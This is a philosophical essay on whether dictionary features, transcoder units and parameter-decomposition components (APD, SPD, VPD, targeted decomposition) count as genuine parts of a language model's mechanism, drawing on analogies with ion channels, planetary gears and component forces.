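One reply is that computers have parts like this. A memory register stays in place while its contents change. Perhaps a direction is like a register and its coefficient is like the register's contents. But a residual stream has infinitely many directions, and we could call any of them a register. We could single out the directions that earlier layers write along and later layers respond to.

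The other reply is to concede that features are properties rather than parts. The parts would then be the stream, the heads and the neurons, and they would work partly because of their features, as a sodium channel works partly because of the charge on its helix. This seems right for the features of a sparse autoencoder. The explanation of "Austin" would change very little, since mechanists have always included properties in their explanations.

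But a property that nothing responds to does not belong in the explanation either. The example neuron with read weights (1, 2) does not respond to the direction (2, −1). Even if no later neuron or head responded to it, an autoencoder might still find a feature there, because it is trained to copy the vector accurately, regardless of what the network does next. According to *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (Bal, 2026), researchers evaluate sparse autoencoders mainly by correlational measures, which would not detect this problem.

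Transcoders can also learn to copy parts of a layer's output that make no difference to the model's behaviour. In *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026) kept only the most active neurons in each layer of a model and trained a simple correction for their output. The result copied the layer's output less accurately than a transcoder did, but preserved the model's predictions better.

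The obvious remedy is to demand causal evidence. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) requires a feature to be "predictive of, and causally relevant to" a concept. *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins* (2026) cites a similar definition by Freiesleben, under which the piece of the model must be active when the concept occurs in the input, and manipulating it must change the concept's role in the prediction. These definitions exclude unread features, but they also mean that training a dictionary is not enough to establish a part.

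### Feature splitting

Dictionaries of different sizes split the same vectors into different features. Bricken and colleagues found one feature for base64, a way of writing data as text, but in a larger dictionary three features replaced it, for letters, digits and encoded ASCII characters. This is called feature splitting. Ameisen and colleagues also observed it, using twelve prompts that Claude 3.5 Haiku completes with "during". A true "say 'during'" feature would be active on all twelve, but they found no such feature, and the features became more specialised as the transcoder grew.

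Leask and colleagues moved features from larger dictionaries into smaller ones. Some additions reduced the reconstruction error, so the smaller dictionary had lacked something. Others increased it by duplicating what was already there. The researchers also trained a second autoencoder on the directions of the first, and it split an "Einstein" feature into "scientist", "Germany" and "famous person", among others. So small dictionaries are incomplete, and the features in large ones can often be divided further.

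The sparsity penalty can cause this by itself. Suppose a network represents "blue" and "square" as two arrows of length 1 at right angles. A blue square then needs two coefficients of 1, which add up to 2. A single "blue square" arrow of length 1, pointing halfway between them, needs one coefficient of about 1.41. If the penalty is the sum of the coefficients, training will favour the combined feature wherever the dictionary has room for it, even if the network uses colour and shape separately.

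Williams and colleagues reply that splitting is a problem only for those who expect a single true decomposition. Biologists describe the same process in terms of cells or of ion channels, depending on what they want to know, and both descriptions can be correct. Leask and colleagues similarly advise choosing the dictionary size that suits the task.

This reply works well for base64, where the narrow features divide up the cases that the broad one covers. It is less convincing for the blue square, because whether later layers respond to colour separately from shape is a fact about the network, and a preference for short lists of coefficients can't settle it. Pluralism also doesn't explain why dictionaries of the same size disagree. Shabalin and Piotrowski trained pairs of transcoders that differed only in their random starting values. When each transcoder had a million features, only about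 22,000 of them had a close match in the other. If a supposed part disappears when someone repeats the procedure on the same network, we should doubt that the network contains it.

### Curves and straight lines

Some of this instability may also come from the curved shapes that activations form. In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026) gave Llama 3.1 8B, a language model from Meta, prompts that varied mainly in one respect, such as the day, the temperature or a colour. The activations lay along curves and bent surfaces, with similar meanings close together, and the days of the week formed a loop. When the researchers gradually moved an activation from the centre of the "Wednesday" examples to the centre of the "Thursday" ones, the probabilities of the model's answers also changed smoothly, so the curve mattered to the model's behaviour.

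A dictionary can describe a loop only with straight directions. It could give each day its own direction, or it could use four (up, down, left and right) as coordinates for the whole circle. Bhalla and colleagues call the first approach, which uses many local features, tiling. There are many equally good ways to tile a curve, which would explain why two training runs produce different dictionaries. The interpretability company Goodfire's May 2026 post *Can SAEs Capture Neural Geometry?* reports that dictionaries for real models fall between these two approaches, with several features overlapping on each stretch of the curve. The post calls this dilution. On the temperature curve, for example, a feature labelled "Cold weather and its effects" is active at one end and a feature for extreme heat at the other.

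If that is right, a "Wednesday" direction is a poor candidate for a part, because it marks one position on a larger structure. Goodfire also describes an addition module in the same Llama model that works on circular representations of numbers, so other parts of a network can use a whole curve.

Defenders of dictionaries can answer that the curve is still recoverable. Goodfire clusters features by which ones tend to be active together or to exclude each other, then looks at the shape each cluster covers. This keeps activations as candidate parts but gives up the single direction as the unit. Bhalla and colleagues propose geometric objects as the basic units instead, though they admit that their term for these shapes, "manifold", is partly convention and "partly hope".

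### A substitute that computes differently

Bushnaq and colleagues' objection to substitutes applies to transcoders. The wider replacement can carry out computations that the original architecture could not, so it may learn a different internal structure while giving the same outputs. Bushnaq and colleagues regard feature splitting as one symptom of this problem.

Ameisen and colleagues acknowledge that a cross-layer transcoder can misdescribe how a model works, and they describe a likely case. Given "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", a model has to supply "Denmark". When they used a separate transcoder for each layer, the graph contained "Copenhagen" and "Denmark" features that reinforced one another in a chain through the layers. The cross-layer transcoder collapsed repeated steps into single early features, so its graph no longer showed this mutual reinforcement. If the original model does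 work by mutual reinforcement, the simpler graph misdescribes it.

Two kinds of measurement suggest that the problem is real. Ameisen and colleagues made the same change to a model and to its substitute and compared the effects. One layer later, the effects pointed in similar directions, with a cosine similarity of about 0.8 (1 would be a perfect match), but the discrepancies grew considerably over further layers. Shabalin and Piotrowski compared Jacobians, tables of how much each output of a layer changes when one of its inputs changes slightly. For one layer of Google's Gemma 3 4B, the similarity between the transcoder's Jacobian and the original layer's was only about 0.3. Features that closely matched an individual neuron accounted for nearly all of that similarity, and the remaining features alone had a similarity of about 0.05.

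The best reply is that a transcoder only supplies hypotheses, which researchers then test on the original model. In the Dallas experiment, they changed Claude's own activations, and its answer changed. This is strong evidence that the "Texas" direction matters in Claude. It is weaker evidence about the steps in between, because many sequences of steps could lead from Texas to Austin. There is good reason to think a transcoder unit corresponds to a part of the original when it matches something there, as the neuron-like units do. For other units, the evidence is that the transcoder produces similar outputs to the original from the same inputs.

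### Influence and operation

Even a perfectly faithful attribution graph wouldn't determine what a feature does with the contributions it receives. The number on an arrow from feature s to feature t is a × w, where a is the coefficient of s on the given prompt and w is the strength of the connection. This product is the amount s contributes to the total at t.

Suppose features A and B both have a coefficient of 1 and connect to a third feature with strengths 2 and 3. The arrows then have values of 2 and 3, which add up to 5. The third feature uses a JumpReLU, whose threshold could be 4 or 1.

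| A, B | Total | Output with threshold 4 | Output with threshold 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 1 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| 1, 0 | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| 0, 1 | 3 | 0 | 3 |

With a threshold of 4, the feature activates only when A and B are both active, whereas with a threshold of 1, either is enough. When both are active, the two versions have the same nodes and arrows in the attribution graph, so nobody could tell from the graph which operation took place.

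Bushnaq and colleagues describe this as the difference between an attribution graph and a computational graph. A computational graph includes the functions that connect its nodes, so running it produces the output. An attribution graph records only how strongly each node influenced the others, and nobody can compute the output from it without the original model. They concede that their own graphs, which connect pieces of the weights, have the same defect and leave their explanations incomplete. This defect is therefore no reason to prefer weights to activations. They have begun to study how the pieces interact at the network's nonlinearities, but consider the results preliminary.

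The gap is wider where attention matters. Ameisen and colleagues give the example of a text that mentions "Aunt Sally" and later ends with "Aunt". Their graph links the earlier "Sally" to the prediction "Sally", but because they hold the attention patterns fixed, it doesn't show that the model attended to "Sally" because "Aunt" came before it. *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) extends the method to explain attention patterns in terms of features as well.

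Machamer and colleagues wanted a verb for every arrow in a diagram of a mechanism. Readers of attribution graphs usually supply "promotes" or "inhibits", which give little more than the direction of an effect. A researcher who wants to replace "promotes" with "detects both" or "detects either" has to know the receiving feature's threshold and the strengths of its incoming connections, which in the original network depend on the weights and nonlinearities.

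## Parameter components as candidate parts

Training fixes the thresholds and connection strengths that determine whether a feature detects "both" or "either", so some researchers take the weights apart. A weight matrix can be split into a sum of simpler matrices in infinitely many ways, but the inputs a network receives can make one way better than another.

The 2 by 2 identity matrix, which returns every input unchanged, is the sum of one matrix that turns (x, y) into (x, 0) and another that turns it into (0, y). These two matrices work along the axes. The identity is equally the sum of two matrices that work along the diagonals, one that turns (x, y) into (x + y)/2 times (1, 1) and another that turns it into (x − y)/2 times (1, −1). All four matrices have rank one, meaning that each reads a single direction and writes along a single direction.

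| Input | Axis pieces contribute | Diagonal pieces contribute |
|---|---|---|
| (3, 3) | (3, 0) and (0, 3) | (3, 3) and (0, 0) |
| (3, −3) | (3, 0) and (0, −3) | (0, 0) and (3, −3) |
| (3, 0) | (3, 0) and (0, 0) | (1.5, 1.5) and (1.5, −1.5) |

If every input lies on a diagonal, the diagonal split needs only one piece per input and the axis split needs two. If every input lies on an axis, the reverse is true. If inputs point in all directions, nearly all of them need both pieces with either split, so there is no reason to prefer one.

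The matrix is the same in all three cases, so nobody could choose between the splits from the weights alone. Mechanists needn't object to this, because on their view a part belongs to the mechanism for some behaviour, and a network's behaviour is what it does over a range of inputs.

### One vector for each job

In January 2025, Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues introduced attribution-based parameter decomposition in *Interpretability in Parameter Space*. The method treats all of a network's weights as one long vector and splits it into parameter components, which are vectors of the same length that add up to the original. Suppose a network stores the fact that the sky is blue in neurons scattered over several layers. Braun and colleagues contend that a single component can cover all the weights involved, which no single neuron, head or layer could do. Removing that component should change the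 output when, and only when, the network uses the fact.

They want the components to add up to the original weights and to be as simple as possible, with only a few needed for any one input. The aim is the shortest description of what the network does. They say a neuron-by-neuron description would also be perfectly accurate, but it would be needlessly long, and many of its units would have several unrelated functions.

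Training repeats the same steps many times. The procedure runs the original network on an input and estimates how much each component contributed, by calculating how the output would respond to small changes in the weights. It adds up the k components with the highest estimates and runs the network again with only those weights. It then adjusts the components to reduce three losses:

faithfulness loss = mean squared difference between θ and P₁ + P₂ + … + P_C

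minimality loss = D(f(x; θ), f(x; κ))

simplicity loss = a penalty that grows with the ranks and layers the selected components span

Here θ is the original weight vector, the P's are the components, κ is the sum of the selected ones, f(x; θ) is the network's output on input x with weights θ, and D measures how far apart two outputs are.

The method worked on three toy networks. One was trained to compute 100 simple functions with 50 neurons, and Braun and colleagues found components that matched the functions rather than the neurons. In some experiments they also trained intermediate activations to match the original network's, because components could otherwise produce the right outputs by a different computation. A method that starts from the weights can therefore still have the same problem as transcoders.

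Scaling up was difficult because each component takes as much memory as the whole network, researchers have to choose k in advance, and estimates of each component's contribution are often poor.

### Causal importance and random masks

Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey (2025), in *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition*, dealt with these problems in June 2025. They split each weight matrix W separately into rank-one pieces called subcomponents:

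W ≈ u₁v₁ᵀ + u₂v₂ᵀ + … + u_C v_Cᵀ

On an input x, subcomponent c contributes (v_c · x) u_c, so v_c is its read direction and u_c is its write direction. Subcomponents use far less memory than full components, and researchers can group them into components afterwards.

A matrix can have more subcomponents than rows or columns, which allows for superposition. In one experiment, a toy network represented five features in two dimensions, as five arrows around a circle. Two subcomponents would be enough to make up the first weight matrix, but most inputs would then need both. With five subcomponents, one per feature, an input that contains one feature needs only one. The method had 20 subcomponents available. It found the five and shrank the other fifteen to almost nothing.

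The method no longer estimates contributions. It learns which pieces it can remove. For every subcomponent, a small helper network predicts a causal importance g on the current input, from 0 (removing the piece makes no difference) to 1 (the network needs it). The procedure then multiplies the subcomponent by a mask:

m = g + (1 − g) × r

where r is a random number between 0 and 1. A piece with g = 1 always stays at full strength. A piece with g = 0 can end up anywhere between absent and fully present. With g = 0.2 and r = 0.5, the mask is 0.6.

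Training balances four losses. One keeps the sum of the subcomponents close to the original weights. Two penalise changes in the output under masking, one with every matrix masked at once and the other with one layer masked at a time. The last penalises high causal importance, because the helpers could otherwise avoid the output penalties by assigning high importance to every subcomponent.

To test the method, Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey inserted a 2 by 2 identity matrix into the middle of the toy network. The five arrows pass through it in five different directions, so however the matrix is split in two, some inputs need both pieces. The method found two subcomponents that add up to the identity, where attribution-based decomposition had failed. *Making sense of parameter space decomposition* (2025), an explanatory essay, points out that this pair has no special meaning. Because the network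 needs both pieces on every input, researchers would group them and recover the identity as one component. The candidate part is then the pair, and there is little reason to count either piece as a part on its own.

The same essay considers a network that represents the time of day as an angle, like the hand of a 24-hour clock. To compute the time three hours later, the network has to turn the hand by 45 degrees. Two rank-one pieces are enough for any such rotation. For a six-hour step, a quarter turn that sends (x, y) to (−y, x), one piece reads (1, 0) and writes (0, 1), and the other reads (0, 1) and writes (−1, 0). A transcoder would tend to learn a separate feature for each time of day. For curved representations like the loop of weekdays, a component of the weights can therefore describe what the network does much better than a transcoder's features can.

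The two methods disagreed about a toy network that computes 100 functions with 50 neurons. Braun and colleagues had split its second matrix, which carries the neurons' results onwards, into about 100 components, roughly one per function. The stochastic method found 50 subcomponents that act together as a single component, the whole matrix. Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey think the earlier answer was wrong because of a poor choice of k, though they say they had originally been unsure which answer to expect. The later answer is probably better, since it reproduces the network's computations more closely. But toy networks are supposed to have known answers, and here the researchers partly inferred the "ground truth" from the decomposition.

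### Why unneeded pieces must be harmless

The method switches unneeded pieces on at random because removing them all would let a false split of the identity matrix look simpler than the genuine ones. Suppose that the inputs lie on both axes and both diagonals, and that a decomposition contains all four pieces from the opening example. A single axis piece returns (3, 0) when given (3, 0), and a single diagonal piece returns (3, 3) when given (3, 3). This decomposition needs only one piece for each input, whereas each genuine split needs two for some inputs.

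The four pieces add up to twice the identity, but a filler equal to minus the identity corrects the sum, and the helper can mark the filler as never needed. This decomposition would be sparser than both genuine ones, even though the helper performs part of the computation by choosing a different piece for each direction. Random masks reveal the problem, because if the piece for the diagonal (1, 1) comes on while the input is (3, 0), it adds (1.5, 1.5), and the output becomes (4.5, 1.5) instead of (3, 0).

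In their 2026 work on language models, Bushnaq and colleagues describe an extreme case of this. For every training example x, they imagine a component that produces the network's exact output on x, and they give it a causal importance of 1 on x and 0 everywhere else. One more component, which is never needed, equals the real weights minus the sum of the others. The components add up to the weights, only one matters on each training example, and every output matches the network's. But they form a giant lookup table, which someone could construct without looking inside the network and which gives no information about what the network would do on a new input.

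To exclude such tables, Bushnaq and colleagues require every set of components that includes the needed ones to produce the original output. The lookup table fails because switching on the component for a second example ruins the output on the first. The requirement also means that if one set of components is enough for input A and another is enough for input B, the two sets together must work for both. We should expect this of parts. A heart uses the same valves for every beat, whereas the lookup table uses a new component for every example.

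The rule also counts pieces that cancel each other out as causally important. Suppose one piece adds 5 to a token's score and another subtracts 5. Removing both changes nothing, but removing only one changes the score. In a real case, Bushnaq and colleagues looked for the subcomponents their language model needs to close an angle bracket after "< u , v". When they completely removed all the others, 14 subcomponents were enough to predict the bracket. Those 14 were no longer enough when they restored the others at the worst possible strengths. A set that still worked under milder adversarial choices of strength had 158 subcomponents.

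### Searching for the worst masks

Random masks seldom include the most damaging combinations. When Bushnaq and colleagues trained a decomposition with random masks alone, they could find settings of the supposedly unneeded subcomponents that made its outputs worse than random ones. Their April 2026 method, adversarial parameter decomposition (VPD), therefore adjusts the values of r step by step in the direction that increases the difference from the original output, while training the subcomponents to keep that difference small.

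| Demand | Meaning | How VPD pursues it |
|---|---|---|
| Parameter faithfulness | The pieces add up to the original weights | A leftover term for each matrix, with a penalty on its size |
| Minimality | Few pieces matter on any one input | A penalty on causal importance |
| Mechanistic faithfulness | Any set that includes the needed pieces gives the original output | Random masks and worst-case masks |
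| Simplicity | Each piece involves as little machinery as possible | Rank one, and an extra penalty on pieces that matter often |

The two penalties on importance have these forms:

minimality penalty = (s₁ + s₂ + … + s_C) / N

frequency penalty = (s₁ log₂(1 + s₁) + s₂ log₂(1 + s₂) + … + s_C log₂(1 + s_C)) / N

Here N is the number of token positions in a batch of text, and s_c is the sum of gᵖ for subcomponent c over those positions. The exponent p falls from 2 to 0.4 during training, so s_c becomes more like a count of the positions where the subcomponent matters at all.

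The method includes a frequency penalty because a rank-one piece can still do two unrelated jobs, for example one when its reading is strongly positive and another when it is strongly negative. Suppose such a piece matters at 500 positions out of 1,000. Before dividing by N, its frequency penalty is 500 × log₂(501), or about 4,484. Two separate pieces that each matter at 250 positions have a combined penalty of about 3,986, so training favours splitting the jobs. The minimality penalty is the same either way. Bushnaq and colleagues admit they have no general measure of how simple a piece of computation is, and that other penalties might work better.

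The opponent can be too strong. Imagine 100 unneeded pieces, half of which raise a score by 0.01 each and half of which lower it by 0.01 each, so that together they have no effect. An opponent that removes only the second half raises the score by 0.5, although no single piece matters. To prevent the opponent from tailoring its removals this way, Bushnaq and colleagues make it use the same settings for all the texts in a batch when they evaluate a decomposition. They have no firm answer to how much resistance is enough, but suggest judging by the removals that someone might actually want to make. They also concede that the unneeded pieces in such a case are slightly involved in the output. On this account, pieces matter to varying degrees, and which ones to list as parts depends partly on what the list is for.

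The helper is also a reason for some caution. In VPD it is a single transformer that reads the model's activations at every layer and position, including later positions in the text, which the model cannot use when it makes a prediction. Going by its published dimensions, it has roughly 540 million weights, eight times as many as the model it helps to decompose. It can only mark which pieces are safe to remove, and the masks are meant to prevent it from doing any of the model's computation. The case for the pieces therefore depends heavily on how well the decomposition performs against the opponent.

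### A small language model in ten thousand pieces

Bushnaq and colleagues applied VPD to the 24 weight matrices in the layers of their 67-million-parameter model, but not to the embeddings. They started with 38,912 subcomponents, and 9,972 were still in use after training. On average, about 2% of these (205) matter at any one position in a text.

Many of the pieces have recognisable roles. One piece of an attention layer matters on the word "it", and another matters on words such as "there" when a form of "to be" is likely to follow. A few pieces are nearly always needed, including two that together direct attention to the previous token and matter on 96.7% and 99.8% of tokens.

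The researchers measured the model's loss to see how much of the model the pieces capture. Loss is lower when the model gives more probability to the actual next tokens. The researchers also determined how far into its original training the model first reached each loss.

| What the model runs with | Loss | Share of original training that gives this loss |
|---|---|---|
| The original weights | 2.71 | 100% |
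| All subcomponents, without the leftover terms | 2.72 | 82.4% |
| Random masks | 2.84 | 26.9% |
| Only pieces with causal importance above 0 | 2.94 | 11.8% |
| Only pieces with causal importance above 0.5 | 3.02 | 8.0% |

Although the losses look close together, the last column shows that keeping only the needed pieces gives a model about as good as the original was after an eighth of its training or less. Bushnaq and colleagues say that they could easily improve this score by training for it, but that a better score wouldn't mean the pieces captured more of the computation. For comparison, they cite a result in which replacing just one layer of GPT-4 with a sparse autoencoder gave a model equivalent to one with 10% of the training, though they caution against comparing different models this way.

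The worst-case results are weaker. They are measured by KL divergence from the original model, which is 0 when two models give every token the same probability. The divergence is 0.83 after the opponent takes 20 steps, 1.35 after 40, 3.84 after 80, 25.3 after 160 and 40.2 after 320. A model that ignored the text and gave all 50,277 tokens in the vocabulary equal probability could not score above about 10.8, so some combinations of supposedly unneeded pieces wreck the model completely. So far, VPD meets its most important requirement only against a fairly weak opponent. Bushnaq and colleagues don't expect full resistance, for the reason given above, but they think much more is achievable.

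### Comparison with transcoders

Bushnaq and colleagues also trained transcoders on the same model and replaced all four of its MLP layers at once, first with transcoders and then with VPD's pieces. VPD raised the loss less than the transcoders did for the same number of active pieces. This held whether they counted the active pieces in each matrix, the pieces needed to reconstruct each layer or the total number of weights in use.

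The comparison was somewhat unfair, as the researchers acknowledge. They had trained VPD to preserve the model's final output, but the transcoders had learned to copy the layers' activations. When the researchers gave the methods matching objectives, VPD's clear advantage disappeared. VPD still did reasonably well on objectives it hadn't been trained on, whereas the transcoders did not. This is good evidence that splitting the weights loses little accuracy. It doesn't show that weight pieces are better candidates for parts, since a decomposition can be sparse and accurate without matching how the network works.

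The result on feature splitting is more relevant. The researchers gave VPD between half and four times the usual number of subcomponents, and the number in use, as counted for this test, stayed between 6,500 and 7,000. Transcoders used nearly all of the extra features they were given. The requirement about subsets should keep VPD's count stable, because narrow pieces that divide up one computation interfere with each other when they are active together. The count's stability across these settings is some reason to think that it reflects the network.

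The number of pieces could be stable across runs even if the pieces themselves differ. Vigouroux and Sharkey (2026), in *Targeted Recovery of Weight-Space Mechanisms From Neural Networks*, compared full VPD decompositions of this model that started from different random values. On average, the best match for a write direction had a cosine similarity of 0.48, and for a read direction 0.51, where 1 would be a perfect match. These averages correspond to an angle of about 60 degrees, whereas unrelated directions in a space this large would be almost at right angles. The runs therefore have something in common, but their pieces are far from the same.

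Some of the disagreement may be harmless. If one run split the identity along the axes and another along the diagonals, the best matches would have a similarity of only 0.71, even though both runs had found the same component. Researchers would have to compare groups of subcomponents to determine how much of the disagreement is of this kind. Bushnaq and colleagues have a procedure for grouping subcomponents that matter at the same time, but they say they haven't tuned it carefully and rarely used it. The doubt about transcoder features that vanish in a second run therefore also applies to VPD's individual subcomponents.

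### Decomposing only what a task needs

In July 2026, Vigouroux and Sharkey developed targeted parameter decomposition, a version of parameter decomposition that takes less compute. It identifies only the pieces that a network uses on chosen inputs, such as code in one programming language.

Training on the chosen inputs alone doesn't work well. Suppose they all lie along (1, 1) and a piece has to return them unchanged. It could read the average of the two coordinates and write it along (1, 1), or it could do the same with only the first coordinate. Both pieces return (3, 3) for (3, 3), but on (3, −3) the first contributes nothing and the second contributes (3, 3). Since both fit the chosen inputs equally well, the method may produce a piece that interferes on other inputs.

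Vigouroux and Sharkey therefore train on ordinary text alongside the chosen inputs. Each matrix gets a catch-all component, equal to whatever the subcomponents leave over. This component is always present on ordinary text, but on the chosen inputs an adversary weakens it by damaging amounts, so the subcomponents have to work without it. Anything the network uses only on other text ends up in the catch-all and doesn't have to be decomposed.

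The method found 1,638 subcomponents when applied to the same four-layer model on CSS, the language that sets the appearance of web pages. It used about 7% of the computation that the full decomposition had taken. A model made of these subcomponents alone behaved much like the original on CSS, with a divergence of about 0.6. On every other language tested, the divergence was 2 or more, and on English the reduced model mostly predicted "the". One subcomponent mattered for indentation in CSS but not in Python.

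Another experiment used a 12-layer model and two common lines of Python, "import numpy as np" and "import pandas as pd". The method found 248 subcomponents. Some mattered only for completing "np", some only for "pd" and some for both. Vigouroux and Sharkey chose two pairs of the specialised subcomponents and swapped their write directions, adjusting only for size. The model then completed the numpy line with "pd" and the pandas line with "np", and its predictions on most other text hardly changed.

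Training had never rewarded swaps like this, so their success is better evidence than a reconstruction score. It suggests that the read and write directions of these pieces are separable in the network, with the read direction determining when the connection applies and the write direction what it contributes. Bushnaq and colleagues had similarly rewritten a single subcomponent so that their model completed emoticons with a surprised face.

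Vigouroux and Sharkey say the example was easy because it involves two short memorised sequences. They also warn that networks sometimes have several redundant mechanisms for one task. If a few are enough to reproduce the output, the rest may end up in the catch-all. Similarly, a biologist who counted as parts only what an organism couldn't live without might leave out the second kidney.

### Source code and running behaviour

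Supporters of these methods also have a general argument for starting with the weights. Goodfire's *Towards Scalable Parameter Decomposition* compares studying activations to trying to understand a program from the values of its variables while it runs, without reading the source code. It argues that computations "actually live" in the weights and that activations reflect them only indirectly. Goodfire's *Paper Summary* of the VPD work similarly argues that sparse autoencoders decode the inputs and outputs of a model's computations, not the model itself.

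This is right about what a list of activations leaves out. Two networks can have the same activations on one input and respond differently to the next because their weights differ. To know how "Dallas" leads to "Texas", and what else would have led there, we have to learn something about the weights.

But it doesn't follow that activations are mere by-products. One nerve cell releases neurotransmitter molecules and the next responds to them, and biologists count these molecules among the parts of the mechanism. Similarly, the output of one layer is the input of the next. The comparison with software also supports this, since source code doesn't sort a list until somebody runs it. Olah used much the same comparison to argue for starting with the activations, so it can hardly settle the question in favour of the weights.

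Goodfire also objects that methods based on activations reveal more about the dataset than about the computation. The identity example shows that the data influence how the weights divide up too, but the pieces must still add up to the network's actual weights. Bushnaq and colleagues stress that any combination of their components is a setting of weights that the original network could have had. Their method therefore has an advantage over transcoders, because it doesn't require guessing at a new architecture.

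A more basic worry is that the pieces may not be entities at all. Every split adds up to the right total, so adding up is no evidence that the pieces are real. The computer stores the identity matrix as two ones and two zeros, and none of the halves in the diagonal split appears in its memory. Similarly, physicists can split the force of gravity on a sledge into one part along the slope and another into it, but gravity is still a single force. Some splits differ from the rest because the network uses their pieces on different occasions and someone can remove or rewire one piece without disturbing the others. The numpy experiment shows this for a few pieces, but nobody has shown it for most of the ten thousand in the full decomposition.

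All of this assumes that networks are modular. Bushnaq and colleagues assume that a typical network doesn't use all of its mechanisms, or not all to the same extent, on every input. If it did, they say, nobody could separate it into functional units. In a reply under *[Linkpost] Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, one of the researchers grants that the method would struggle if a layer contained many circuits all in use at every position. For example, if an identity matrix is split into two pieces that are both always necessary, there is no basis in the data for preferring that split over another.

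The assumption is plausible for memorised facts and the syntax of particular languages, but less so for abilities that a model uses all the time. Bushnaq and colleagues make their strongest claim on the condition that one first accepts that "ground truth" mechanisms exist outside toy networks, and the assumption bears on that condition too. Meeting all four demands doesn't by itself establish that such mechanisms exist, because training the decomposition will return the best set of pieces it can find even for a network with no natural division.

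## Whether something fixed throughout a run can be a part

If pieces of the weights are among a network's parts, then something can take part in a process without changing during it. There is a simple argument that this is impossible. The version below is a reconstruction, because its premises come from separate works that do not draw the conclusion.

1. A part of a mechanism must engage in activities.
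2. Activities produce change.
3. A parameter component does not change during a forward pass.
4. So a parameter component is not a part of the mechanism.

The first premise comes from Kaiser, who reasons that an entity that does nothing cannot be relevant to the phenomenon. The second is close to the wording of Machamer and colleagues, who call activities "the producers of change". For the third, *Rejecting Cognitivism* (2023), a philosophical paper on deep learning, notes that the weights stay fixed once training ends, whereas activations are always specific to one input.

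The conclusion doesn't follow from these premises. Premise 2 is about the changes an activity brings about, and premise 3 is about whether the component itself changes. A piece of the weights might help to change the residual stream without itself changing. The argument needs a further premise that whatever engages in producing a change must itself change.

### Catalysts, channels and gears

A catalyst speeds up a reaction without being used up, which shows that a part of a mechanism can end up as it began. In a car's exhaust system, carbon monoxide and oxygen settle on a platinum surface, combine there and leave as carbon dioxide. The platinum changes briefly during this process, because it forms bonds with the molecules that settle on it, and these bonds break when the molecules leave. A weight doesn't change at all during a run, so the catalyst doesn't show that something as fixed as a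 weight can be a part.

An open membrane channel is a better test. Kaiser counts its staying open as an activity, and the pore doesn't change while ions move through it. A defender of the extra premise could reply that the channel opened earlier in the same signal and will close later. But then whether the channel counts as a part depends on when the explanation starts. An explanation of only the sodium inflow, starting just after the channel opened, would have to leave out the channel that the sodium comes in through.

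The clearest case of a fixed part is the outer ring of a planetary gearbox. Most gears change position as they turn, but engineers often bolt this one to the housing. The ring has teeth on its inside, and small gears roll between it and a central gear. Its number of teeth affects the gearbox's output. If the central gear has 20 teeth and the ring has 60, the frame that carries the small gears turns once for every four turns of the central gear. With an 80-tooth ring and small gears to fit, the frame would turn once for every five. The bolted ring never moves, and a perfectly rigid one would not even bend. It is still a part of the gearbox, and it has an activity, which is pushing back on the teeth that press against it.

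The ring's relations to other things change, since different teeth meet it at different moments, but a weight's relations change too. The example neuron's second read weight, 2, multiplies 1 on the input (1, 1) and −1 on the input (1, −1). The argument fails whether or not a change of relations is enough, because premise 3 is false if it is, and the ring gear is a counterexample to the extra premise if it isn't.

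Mechanists expect parts to be fairly stable. Kaiser lists stability among the main features of entities and cites Carl Craver's description of them as "stable clusters of properties". Kaiser also allows entities to be involved passively, which suits weights, since a weight could take part in a multiplication much as a gene takes part when an enzyme transcribes it.

The argument from fixity is partly right. A gearbox's fixed ring can't explain why the gearbox started turning at noon, and a weight can't by itself explain why a network gave different outputs on two inputs. But not every part has to explain the mechanism's timing.

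### Strengths of connections

A more serious objection is that fixed things can be parts, but weights are not things. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy defines weights as the strengths of the connections between a network's units. Neuroscientists similarly speak of the strength of a synapse, the junction where one nerve cell passes signals to another. The synapse is an entity, and its strength is one of its properties.

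This is convincing for a single weight. It means that the part is the connection, or the neuron it belongs to, rather than the weight. Weights still matter, because entities engage in activities by virtue of their properties.

The objection is even stronger against parameter components, because a component may not match the strength of any connection in the network. The identity matrix connects each input coordinate to the output coordinate in the same position and leaves the others unconnected. The diagonal split from the previous section gives it these pieces:

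| Connection | Weight in the network | Piece that reads (1, 1) | Piece that reads (1, −1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| First input to first output | 1 | ½ | ½ |
| First input to second output | 0 | ½ | −½ |
| Second input to first output | 0 | ½ | −½ |
| Second input to second output | 1 | ½ | ½ |

On the input (3, 0), one piece sends 1.5 to the second output and the other sends −1.5. In the network itself, the first input doesn't affect the second output. The values ½ and −½ therefore seem to be the strengths of connections that the network doesn't have.

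Bushnaq and colleagues describe parameter components as "effectively just a different set of coordinates" for the network's parameters. They see this as an advantage because it keeps the method within the original architecture. But coordinates are usually chosen for convenience. The lines a surveyor uses to measure a field can run from north to south or along its hedges, and they aren't part of the field in either case.

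### Are component forces real?

Philosophers of physics have a very similar dispute about forces. Suppose gravity pulls a falling apple down with a force of 5 units and air resistance pushes it up with a force of 2. The apple accelerates as it would under a single downward force of 3. Physicists call the 5 and the 2 component forces and the 3 the resultant, and philosophers disagree about which of them exist.

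Wilson (2009), in *The Causal Argument Against Component Forces*, quotes Nancy Cartwright's view that "Nature does not 'add' forces". Cartwright's example is a body pulled equally in opposite directions. It doesn't move, so it would be odd to say that it has moved several feet to the left and several feet to the right. Wilson also rejects component forces, but for a different reason. The resultant is enough to cause the acceleration, and so are the components together. If both existed, every such acceleration would have two sufficient causes. Lewis Creary instead avoids the duplication by keeping the components and treating the resultant as a mere calculation.

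If a network's stored weights are like resultants and the pieces of a decomposition are like components, Cartwright and Wilson would accept only the stored weights. But Wilson's argument doesn't apply well here, because it assumes that components and resultant are distinct, and nobody thinks of a weight matrix as distinct from the pieces that add up to it.

In *The Composition of Forces*, Massin denies this assumption for forces as well. On Massin's account, 2 of gravity's 5 units cancel the air resistance, and the resultant is the remaining 3 units, the part of gravity that nothing opposes.

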